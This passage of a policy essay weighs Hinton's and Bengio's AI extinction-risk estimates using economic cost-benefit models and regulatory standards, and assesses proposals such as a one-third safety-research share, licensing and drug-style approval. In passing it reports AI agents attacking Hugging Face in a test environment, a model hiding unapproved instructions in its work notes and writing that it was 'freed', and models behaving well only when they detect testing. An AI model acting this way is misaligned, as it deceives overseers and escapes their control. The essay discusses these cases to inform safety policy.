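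### When it makes sense to spend nothing

In 33 percent of the random runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very low or remedies are so ineffective that even the first dollar does more good elsewhere. Jones's rough test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is less than 1, we should spend nothing.

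In Jones's main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The product would fall to 0.6 if a year's GDP removed only a fifth as much of the risk, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Spending would be a mistake in either case. At Hinton's 10 percent the product is 30, so spending nothing would be best only if remedies were about thirty times less effective than Jones assumes.

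This helps to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Even if Hinton's 10 percent is ten times too high, the product is still 3 and there is still a case for spending. Doubts about the remedies weaken that case more. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes, and Jones had to assume his values for effectiveness. A sceptic could accept Hinton's number and still oppose the spending because nobody knows what to spend the money on.

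In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, on mitigation. He did not say what the money should buy. He asked whether we should slow down and invest in safety research, or concentrate on narrow AI for work such as medical research. He also raised the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### Judging one programme at a time

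Jones asks how much a country should spend in total. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whose work he cites, instead propose a way for governments to decide which programmes to fund. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which agencies already use in areas such as road safety, justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They would have governments also spend whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for people not yet born.

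They avoid resting the case on the far future because that argument would justify too much. If trillions of possible future lives count in full, a government ought to impose extreme hardship on living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A democratic government could not adopt such a policy. Some people who care about the far future reply that extinction would be especially bad on many moral views and so deserves extra effort. Both sides can still support any programme that passes the ordinary test.

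A programme passes that test easily if it works at all. The United States has about 340 million people, so lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent 340,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, without counting people in other countries.

Cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about the same whether the risk was 20 percent or 1 percent beforehand. A high estimate strengthens the case for a remedy mainly because there is more risk to remove. A politician who cites Hinton's number in support of a bill therefore still has to explain how much the bill would reduce the risk.

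### Why a worthwhile remedy may not be enough

A remedy can be worth its cost without being sufficient. Suppose Americans spend 1 percent of GDP on AI safety for ten years. That costs $850 a year for each person, or $8,500 in all. At $10 million per life, the programme covers its cost if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, because 0.00085 × $10 million is $8,500. But if the risk started at 10 percent, 9.915 percent would remain.

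The rough formula has the same feature in a more extreme form. If 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its size, then spending ten times as much lowers a 10 percent risk to about 9.8 percent. Under this formula, it would make sense to spend 15 percent of GDP even if the spending barely helped, because lives are so valuable. In the fuller model, spending can remove at most half of the risk. Even if Americans spent 40 percent of GDP a year for a decade, a 10 percent risk would fall only to about 5.3 percent.

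A proposal from Hinton or Bengio can be clearly worth adopting and still be far from adequate. We can use cost-benefit analysis to show that it is worth adopting, but to judge whether it is adequate, we also need to know how much risk is acceptable.

### Whether AI is worth the risk

These calculations assume that somebody will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones considers whether anyone should. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of killing everyone for each year of use, so using it for longer makes people richer but also more likely to die.

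The size of the justified response depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A person with one good television gains something from a second, but very little from a fourth. Economists describe this rate with a number called γ (gamma), and a higher γ also means greater aversion to risk. When γ is 1 (log utility), doubling your consumption always adds the same amount to your well-being. When γ is 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise your well-being above a fixed ceiling.

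Jones compares the value of a year of life with the benefits of growth to find when it is best to stop using AI. A year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. The best time to stop is when the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that is 10. Under log utility this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction rises to 33 percent. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he was surprised to find people in the model willing to take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

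The result is sensitive to the yearly risk and to γ. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit is 5, which is below the present multiple of 6, so nobody should use the AI at all. If the risk stays at 1 percent but γ is 2, people should stop using it after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

In a second version of the model, everyone faces a one-time risk of extinction when AI is adopted. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking under several assumptions about the benefits of AI if things go well.

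| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

His later slides summarize these results as cut-offs of 33 percent under log utility, 2 percent or less with more risk aversion, and 25 percent if AI halves mortality. The "2 percent or less" fits a risk-aversion parameter (γ) of 3 but not of 2, for which the cut-off is 4.9 percent. That 4.9 percent is close to the 5 percent risk that, on one view, would justify closing the field.

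If γ is 2 or 3 and AI only makes people richer, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is too high a risk to accept, even if AI would make everybody infinitely rich. If AI also halves the death rate, the same range is acceptable. Medical progress matters so much because extra years of life, unlike extra televisions, do not lose their value quickly. A person who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying because of AI. Hinton's personal estimate of more than 50 percent is above every cut-off for acceptable risk when γ is 2 or 3.

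Two assumptions make the model's cut-offs for acceptable risk unusually high. In Jones's example, the new technology halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, a huge improvement to expect. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the cut-offs should be lower.

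People in different circumstances would also disagree about the gamble. Poor people gain more from higher consumption, so they have more reason to take a chance than rich people, who already have long and comfortable lives to lose. A single cut-off for all of humanity hides this disagreement.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further than Jones. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill him at once, but without it he will certainly die before long. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy have used, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

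His simplest calculation considers only people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when

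(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. By this standard, even Hinton's personal estimate is no reason to stop.

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people already expect, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Most people also care more about the near future than the distant future. If we discount future years at 3 percent annually, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. With both changes, it is 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range. So a reader who accepts the surgery comparison might still refuse the operation at Hinton's odds.

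Most people see options between launching now and never launching, and Bostrom also calculates how long it is worth waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Roughly, another year's wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the 2.5 percent chance that an average person dies of something else in that year. If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a wait of only about eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19 percent. If the initial risk is 10 percent, the formula gives no reason to wait.

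If research instead halves the risk every year, the best wait is about 1.6 years when the starting risk is 10 percent and 2.6 years when it is 20 percent. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 3.4 percent. The speed of safety research therefore matters more to Bostrom's advice than whether Hinton's estimate is 10 or 20 percent. In more elaborate versions of the model, he finds it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before release, because researchers will learn most from studying the finished system.

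Yudkowsky and Soares, whose call for a global ban Bostrom is answering, think launching superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Under Bostrom's own simple model, launching would also be a mistake at that level of risk. But there are good objections to launching even at a 10 percent risk. Bostrom compares the launch to a dangerous heart operation, but a heart patient decides for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be taking the risk on behalf of eight billion people, including healthy children. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable, but this doesn't give any of them the right to decide for the rest.

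Bostrom also deliberately leaves out people who would be born later, saying he will consider them in future work. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues should accept less risk than he does. The medical benefits justify the risk only if we could not get them without taking it. Bostrom allows that less powerful AI, or medical progress without AI, might produce effective treatments for ageing, and that it would then make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence.

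Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It does show that a 10 percent risk of extinction isn't automatically too high if everyone now alive would otherwise die of something else. But it gives no reason to neglect remedies that lower the risk without much delay, and people who want superintelligence soon should want those remedies as much as anyone.

### What level of risk is tolerable

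Safety regulators usually start by setting a limit on risk. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Designers of large airliners have to show that each potentially catastrophic failure can be expected less than about once in a billion flying hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers 1 in 10,000 a year the highest risk of death that members of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial hazard, and generally regards 1 in a million a year as acceptable. Between those two levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

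The British limit is the easiest to compare with Hinton's estimates, because nuclear core damage may not kill anybody and aviation risk is measured per flying hour, which has no equivalent for AI. Averaged per year, a 10 percent risk of extinction over thirty years is 35 times the British limit, and a 20 percent risk over ten years is more than 200 times the limit. To meet it over thirty years, the total risk would have to fall to about 0.3 percent, so remedies would need to remove 97 percent of a 10 percent risk. The limit applies to the danger to one person, and it would be strange to apply a looser one to the death of everybody at once.

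Bengio's standard is similar. He has said that a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe, or even 0.1 percent, would be too much. We can judge his remedies by that standard. They would have to cut the risk twentyfold to bring it from his 2023 estimate of 20 percent down to 1 percent, and 200-fold to reach 0.1 percent.

That is demanding under his four-part formula. Halving one of the three factors he multiplied to reach 20 percent would still leave a 10 percent risk. To get below 0.1 percent by reducing all three equally, we would have to cut each to about a sixth of its value. A remedy could achieve this alone only if it nearly eliminated one factor.

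Hinton has not named an acceptable level of risk, but he has said that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He has also described refusing to take a bus in Peru because the chance of robbery was about one in five. Robbery is a much smaller loss than extinction, so he should be even less willing to accept a 20 percent chance that everyone dies.

The stories also suggest a more drastic remedy than those Hinton usually proposes. A passenger who learns that a bus is dangerous waits for another or stays where he is, rather than getting on and asking the company to spend more on brake research. Hinton might reply that nobody can keep all of humanity from taking the risk, because if one company or country stopped building AI, others would continue. That is a reason to doubt that people can stop AI, but it doesn't make a 10 percent risk acceptable.

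### When a high risk makes a remedy less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a higher risk may not give us more reason to reduce it when the value of the remedy comes from the long future it protects. If the danger is high now and will stay high, humanity may survive this century and still be destroyed in the next, which makes surviving this century less valuable.

Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v / r. With a risk of 1 percent a century, that is 100 centuries' worth of value, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that, or one century. With a risk of 20 percent, survival is worth only five centuries, so the same one-point reduction is worth a twentieth of a century, twenty times less than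 at 1 percent.

Removing all of this century's risk, r, is worth r × v / r. This equals v, the value of one century, however high the risk was.

The argument depends on the danger persisting. If people face great danger for a few decades while they learn to control AI, and are fairly safe afterwards, surviving those decades is worth a great deal because it leads to a long future. Some economists call such a period a "time of perils". Hinton's statement that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing fits this more hopeful picture. If he instead thinks that every later generation will face a 10 percent risk from ever more powerful machines, a remedy that works only once is worth much less.

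Thorstad's argument does little to weaken Jones's, Shulman and Thornley's case for spending, because most of the benefits they count go to people already alive, who stand to lose a few decades of life. It does more to weaken the claim, based on Hinton's number, that AI safety is worth almost any sacrifice for the sake of the future. It also gives us a reason to prefer lasting remedies. A reliable method of alignment might protect many generations, whereas a one-year delay protects them only if someone uses the year to find such a method.

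### Four questions for any remedy

Neither a high estimate nor a large budget tells us whether a particular proposal is any good. We can ask four questions about each of the remedies that Hinton and Bengio support:

- **Which danger does it act on?** The answer should name at least one of the four probabilities in Bengio's formula.
- **How much of the risk could it remove?** A tenth of a percentage point may be enough to make a remedy worth its cost. To be sufficient by Bengio's standard, the remedies together have to remove at least 95 percent of a 20 percent risk.
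- **What does it cost?** The cost includes money, lost freedom and any delay to useful technology. If Bostrom is right about medicine, a long delay could cost many lives.
- **Could someone carry it out?** An official needs to know who must do what, by when, and how anyone will check. "Develop AI safely" is a sensible aim, but nobody can put it into a budget or break it in a way that a court would recognise.

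## The research spending and regulation they ask for

Hinton and Bengio made their fullest joint proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), written with 23 other researchers, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It called society's response to AI "incommensurate" with how fast the technology might advance. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper gives no probability of catastrophe, but it proposes a specific share of research spending and lists the powers governments should have.

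### A third of the research budget

Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to what these organisations spend on making AI more capable. They cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

Only some of the money would go towards preventing a takeover. The research topics include detecting when a model produces false but convincing answers, understanding what happens inside it, and stopping it from exploiting weaknesses in its shutdown mechanism. Success would lower C in Bengio's formula, the chance that someone makes a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned. But the same third also has to pay for work on bias and for defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Those defences would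 raise D, the chance that society can protect itself. A company could meet the target while spending little on loss of control.

Hinton has asked for similar amounts, usually of computing power instead of money. The Logic reports that he and Bengio argued for an even higher share before settling on a third. In June 2024 Hinton wanted companies to use 20 to 30 percent of their computing power to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That December he called for a law requiring about 30 percent, and guessed that companies were using about 1 percent (The Japan News, *Novel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024). He later told CBS News that the share should be "like a third".

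He went a little further in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna in October 2026, which Krone covered. He said that developers had so far tried only to make AI more intelligent and should put a comparable effort into making it kinder. Taken literally, "comparable" means about half of the total effort, but Bengio and colleagues had already used the word for a third. Hinton's request has therefore stayed roughly the same since 2024, while the systems he worries about have become much more capable.

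### What a third would cost

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. A third of that is about $240 billion, or just under 1 percent of US GDP. This is more than twice the $100 billion that Jones called straightforward to justify, but less than half the spending his cautious formula implies for a risk of only 1 percent.

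Capital spending is only a rough stand-in for a research budget. It pays for buildings and chips that last several years, and it leaves out researchers' salaries. Much of the equipment also serves customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. The one-third proposal would therefore likely cost well under $240 billion a year.

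A closer estimate is possible for Anthropic, which spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A third of that is about $2 billion.

We can compare this with the share Anthropic devotes to safety, which it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out. If that week was typical, 6 percent of the $5.9 billion, or about $360 million, went to safety over six months. To reach a third, Anthropic would have had to spend about $1.6 billion more,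 or a tenth of its revenue for the period.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its percentages conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on experts than on chips. Safety research's share of the total research budget might therefore be higher than 6 percent, but it would have to be more than five times that to meet the target.

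Other companies have published less. CBS News asked the AI companies it had mentioned for the amount of compute they used for safety research, and none of them gave a number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staffing and concluded that investment in safety roles resembled "a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence over four years. The pledge covered a fixed amount, so even if OpenAI kept it in full, it became a smaller share of the company's compute as the company bought more.

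Public funders could not make up the difference from their existing AI budgets. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, while American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. A third of the government's average yearly awards would be less than $600 million.

### How much risk the money could remove

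The proposal is easily worth its cost if the research works at all. At $10 million per life, a year's spending of $240 billion would break even if it prevented 24,000 expected deaths, which is equivalent to lowering the risk of extinction for 340 million Americans by 0.007 percentage points.

Whether it would be enough is much more doubtful. Bengio and colleagues write that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives some idea of what a fairly successful programme might do. In it, a company divides its compute between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, moving compute from customers to safety work, especially early on, cuts it to 14 percent.

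Gan assumed how well safety research works, so the model isn't evidence that the risk would fall by that much. Even if the risk did, the remaining 14 percent would be 14 times the level Bengio has called too high.

The one-third rule might also lower the risk by slowing development. Suppose a company with a fixed R&D budget raises the safety share of its compute from 6 percent to 33 percent. The share left for improving its models falls from 94 to 67 percent. In Gan's main example, the speed of progress depends on the square root of the compute used, so progress would slow by about 16 percent. That would slightly lower A, the chance that people know how to build cheap superhuman AI within ten years. The company could avoid the delay by taking the extra safety compute from what it uses to serve customers.

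The rule would be hard to enforce. An official can measure a company's total compute, and cloud providers can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Safety research is harder to distinguish from ordinary product development, as Gan notes, because legitimate safety work can also make models more capable. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a law required 30 percent without defining safety research, a company could relabel work it was already doing.

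### Powers to license, halt and punish

Bengio and colleagues want governments to require much more from the few developers of the most powerful systems, while leaving small and predictable models largely alone. Developers would have to register important information about their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside auditors would get access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development.

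Developers would also have to write safety cases, as aircraft makers already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. This would put the burden of proof on the company, so a regulator would not have to show that a model is dangerous before restricting it.

The paper asks for much stronger government powers over exceptionally capable systems. It says governments should be prepared to license their development, limit the use of autonomous AI in important social roles, control who has access, and require security that could withstand another country's hackers. Governments should also be able to halt development and deployment if a system shows worrying capabilities. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Russell stressed that the paper calls for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes,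 and complained that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies.

Licensing and halting address both AI takeover and misuse. A government that refuses to license a system keeps criminals from using it and also prevents it from acting on its own goals. Access controls and security mostly reduce misuse, including by people who steal a model, and help less if the system itself is the danger.

Bengio and colleagues would also hold developers liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including those from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it deters extinction poorly because a company cannot lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would amount to $80,000 trillion in damages. Anthropic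 hoped for a stock market value of about $2 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

### Approval before release

In 2026 Hinton repeatedly called for an approval system for AI like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines. He said on a podcast in October that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and called this "the very least we should have for AI", according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. He told the Guardian that companies should have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm.

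Hinton's main argument is that waiting for harm and then suing can be too late. He gave the example of thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects (Tom's Guide, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*). At present, AI companies decide for themselves when a model is ready. Anthropic spent roughly a billion dollars a month on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so the largest developers could afford a billion-dollar approval process like the one for drugs. Most universities could not, which is a good reason for the exemption that Bengio and colleagues propose for low-risk models.

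The comparison with drugs works best for misuse. A regulator can hire biologists to find out whether a chatbot will help design a virus, and security experts to try to get round its safeguards. Hinton often describes the purpose of regulation as preventing misuse. "We need regulations to stop people using it for bad things," he said in The Independent's *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for ‘bad things’* (December 2024). But he also says that solving one problem with AI does not solve the others, according to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (2026).

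A takeover is much harder to test for. In a drug trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. If the drug harms one patient in fifty, they will probably notice, and they can stop the trial before millions of people take it. But nobody can give an AI hundreds of real opportunities to seize power and count how often it does so.

Testers can create artificial opportunities for a model to fail, but good results prove little about rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million successful tests. Even that rate might be too high. Anthropic's monitoring systems analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026, and one failure per million would have meant more than a thousand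 failures that month, most of them harmless but some possibly serious.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave well only because they are being tested. They also warn that existing tests can reveal dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out. Anthropic's draft prospectus says that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and calls this a "significant limitation" on assessing its safety.

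How well approval would protect us from a takeover thus depends on what the regulator does when the evidence is inconclusive. If it approves any model that passes the available tests, approval could prevent a lot of misuse but leave most of the risk of a takeover. If it requires convincing evidence that a superintelligent system would remain under control, the requirement would amount to a ban until somebody could supply that evidence, which no company can do today. Hinton has not said which he wants. His phrase about doing more good than harm does not settle the question, because supporters of a model could cite cures for diseases and opponents could cite a 10 percent chance that everyone dies.

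Approval before release may also come too late. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment and had not been released to the public. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* describes a later, unreleased OpenAI model that, during training, sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into notes summarising its work and once wrote that it was "freed". OpenAI held the model back because of what it found in its own tests, which is some evidence that testing can catch warning signs. But a system that required approval only before release would not control what a company did with such a model internally. Auditing and licensing from the start of development, as Bengio and colleagues propose, would address this better than the FDA model.

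### Sharing safety methods between countries

Hinton wants the approval authority to keep out dangerous chatbots whether they come from America, China or Europe. He also wants an international network of AI safety institutes. According to News.at, he suggested in Vienna that countries could share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how their most intelligent systems work.

The network is meant to prevent a takeover, and it would lower C if it worked. Rival governments might well cooperate on this because none of them wants to lose power to a machine, whereas they have good reasons to keep their cyberattack methods secret. But the network would work only if someone found a reliable way to make AI benevolent, a problem Hinton regards as unsolved, and if countries could share that method without revealing how to build better AI. Sharing it safely may be difficult, for the same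 reason that a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from other research. The network would cost very little, so it is probably worth setting up even if it has only a small chance of spreading a useful discovery.

At the end of October 2026 Hinton also welcomed Austria's proposal for an AI centre in Vienna under the United Nations. He said in a government statement, APA-OTS's *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton begrüßt Österreichs Vorstoß für KI-Zentrum in Wien* (2026), that no country or company can manage the risks alone, and he called the plan "an important contribution" to international cooperation. The Austrian government hopes to follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is also in Vienna. That agency inspects nuclear sites, but Austria has so far described a centre that might provide expertise on evaluating models, setting standards and building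 trust between countries. This expertise would help against both misuse and an AI takeover, but it would not stop a company or government that ignored the advice.

The United Nations has made no decision on the proposed centre, whose cost and timetable are also undecided, News.at reports. Austria presented the proposal at a meeting called by Finland and Norway, whose leaders want international institutions that can set standards for the most advanced models and check that developers meet them. By 23 October, 33 leaders from 31 countries had joined their appeal. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, preferred to start with practical steps such as a pilot scheme for sharing information about serious incidents.

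Hinton supports the stricter Finnish plan, which would make testing and independent evaluation compulsory, according to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026). Donald Trump rejects international regulation and wants American companies to regulate themselves, citing competition with China. Hinton responded by asking whether tobacco companies should have been allowed to design the warnings on cigarette packets, according to Common Dreams. Without the United States, the plan would not bind the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

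### What governments have enacted

The European Union has gone furthest towards what Bengio and colleagues asked for. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that covers the most powerful ones. Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls* compares the EU requirements with Hinton's proposal and stresses that they do not create an international approval system.

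| What Bengio and colleagues asked for | What the EU requires for these models |
|---|---|
| Outside auditors with full access from the start of development | The company evaluates its own model, including by simulating attacks on it |
| Incident reporting | The company reports serious incidents without undue delay |
| Security against state-level hackers | The company protects the model and its physical infrastructure |
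| Proof from the developer that risks are acceptable, and licences for exceptionally capable systems | The company assesses and reduces systemic risks, but needs no licence |
| At least a third of R&D budgets for safety and ethical use | No minimum |

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. The Act covers more than misuse, because a company has to assess systemic risks in general. But the company judges its own model first and does not need permission to release it.

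American law requires less than Hinton and Bengio ask for. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. These were among the milder requests in the Science paper. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology has a risk management framework that recommends testing before deployment, but companies don't have to follow it.

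By late 2026, governments had adopted some of the reporting and testing that Hinton and Bengio wanted, but neither the one-third rule nor drug-style approval. Those two measures are the most likely to delay a profitable model, and they would also do the most to prevent a takeover.

### Ordinary measures and stronger ones

Governments already use audits, licences and research quotas for medicines, aircraft and banks. Someone who believes there is a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction might reasonably expect the people who gave the warning to ask for more. Hinton partly agrees, since he calls drug-style approval the least we should have.

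Bengio and colleagues reasonably reply that governments need ordinary regulatory powers before they can halt a dangerous project. Officials have to know which companies own the largest supercomputers, what they are training, and what their tests have found, and they need experts who can understand this information. Bengio and colleagues therefore urge governments to build the capacity now to license and halt AI development, and to write rules that become stricter automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. They add that if making AI safe remains too difficult, "extreme governance measures" would be necessary. Even someone who wants a complete ban on superintelligence should support much of this, because a government can't enforce a ban on projects it doesn't know about.

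The reply is weaker on when the stronger measures would begin. Bengio and colleagues leave governments to set the limits on risk and do not say which capabilities should trigger a halt in development. They recommend large safety margins because tests can miss a dangerous capability, but they do not say how large. Their own view of the risk also leaves little time. Bengio's 2023 range for human-level AI began at five years, or 2028. More than two years after the Science paper, most governments still could not carry out its recommendations.

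Hinton expects an accident to change politicians' minds. Portfolio reports that he compares the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and thinks an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could follow in 2026 or 2027. It might cause severe power cuts or paralyse the financial system for a week, and he thinks it would alarm every leader except Trump. Governments might then accept licences and halts that they now refuse. But Hinton says people would get no second chance after a takeover, so a disaster could lead to stronger regulation only if it were smaller than a takeover and left enough time to act.

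## Hinton's admission that he has no solution

Hinton has said since 2023 that he doesn't know how to make AI safe. Regulators can delay a dangerous machine, but someone still has to solve that problem. A sceptic might take his admission as a reason to ignore his warning, and a more worried critic might ask why he doesn't oppose building the machines. Since August 2025 he has offered a partial solution, which is to give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby.

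### What he says he doesn't know

At the MIT conference in May 2023, Hinton told the audience that he wished he had a simple solution to push, but he didn't. "I'm not sure there is a solution," he added, according to Courthouse News. Brown reports that he still wanted people to get together, think hard and find out whether one exists.

Two days later he told Reuters that AI might turn out to be more urgent than climate change. He said people know what to do about climate change, which is to "just stop burning carbon", but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) also quotes him asking for a lot of resources to find out.

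Hinton has become more specific since then, but he still doesn't claim to have a method. When he proposed maternal instincts in August 2025, he said it wasn't clear to him how engineers could build them. When an interviewer asked him that November whether anyone had started work on it, he answered "Not really" (quoted in Balogh, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, 2026). In Toronto in April 2026 he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*). On 20 October he told Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, that we do not yet know how to share the planet with superior intelligences without risking loss of control (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, 2026). For his Vienna lecture three days later he offered only "a way of reframing the problem" (TU Wien Informatics,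 *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026).

### Three kinds of missing solution

Having no solution can mean that nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than people. Hinton thinks this technical gap is wide. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) reports him saying that people will not keep control of such machines by "just outthinking them".

Hinton's admission can also mean that nobody has a plan that companies and governments would carry out. A perfect technical method would not help if the people building the most powerful systems refused to use it. Hinton said in 2023 that researchers would have to make AI beneficial in a world where some people want to build robot soldiers, and that this seemed very hard to him.

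Hinton's admission can also mean that no single fix covers every danger. According to Rogelberg, Hinton thinks media companies could deal with fake videos by signing their authentic ones, much as early printers put their names on their work. Signatures would do nothing about an engineered virus or an AI takeover. Lacking a solution in this sense is hardly a failure, since medicine has no single cure for every disease either.

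Hinton's comparison with climate change blurs the difference between lacking a technical solution and lacking the political means to carry it out. He counts ending the burning of carbon as a known answer, even though governments have found it very hard to achieve. By that standard, stopping AI development would be a known answer too. The contrast works better if he meant that engineers can replace coal plants with solar panels or nuclear reactors without depriving people of electricity. In 2023 nobody could offer a safe substitute that would do everything people hope for from superintelligence.

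### Whether a diagnosis needs a cure

Hinton's lack of a remedy is not a good reason to doubt his estimate of the risk of extinction, because a warning can be true even if the person who gives it cannot remove the danger. Doctors can diagnose Huntington's disease with a genetic test, and nobody doubts the result just because the disease has no cure. But Hinton has no such test for the risk of extinction, which is a good reason to question his estimate, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

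Hinton's lack of a solution is part of his evidence for the risk. If engineers had a reliable method of alignment, the chance that someone makes a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C in Bengio's formula) would be low. Romero (2023) writes in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* that Hinton is worried because he doesn't know what will happen.

How much we can learn from the lack of a solution depends on how hard people have looked for one. Hinton had barely started looking in May 2023. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton regrets concentrating on getting AI to work and wishes he had "thought about safety issues, too". His failure to find a solution within a few months is weak evidence about whether one exists. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for superintelligence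 is stronger evidence, because he works on alignment there.

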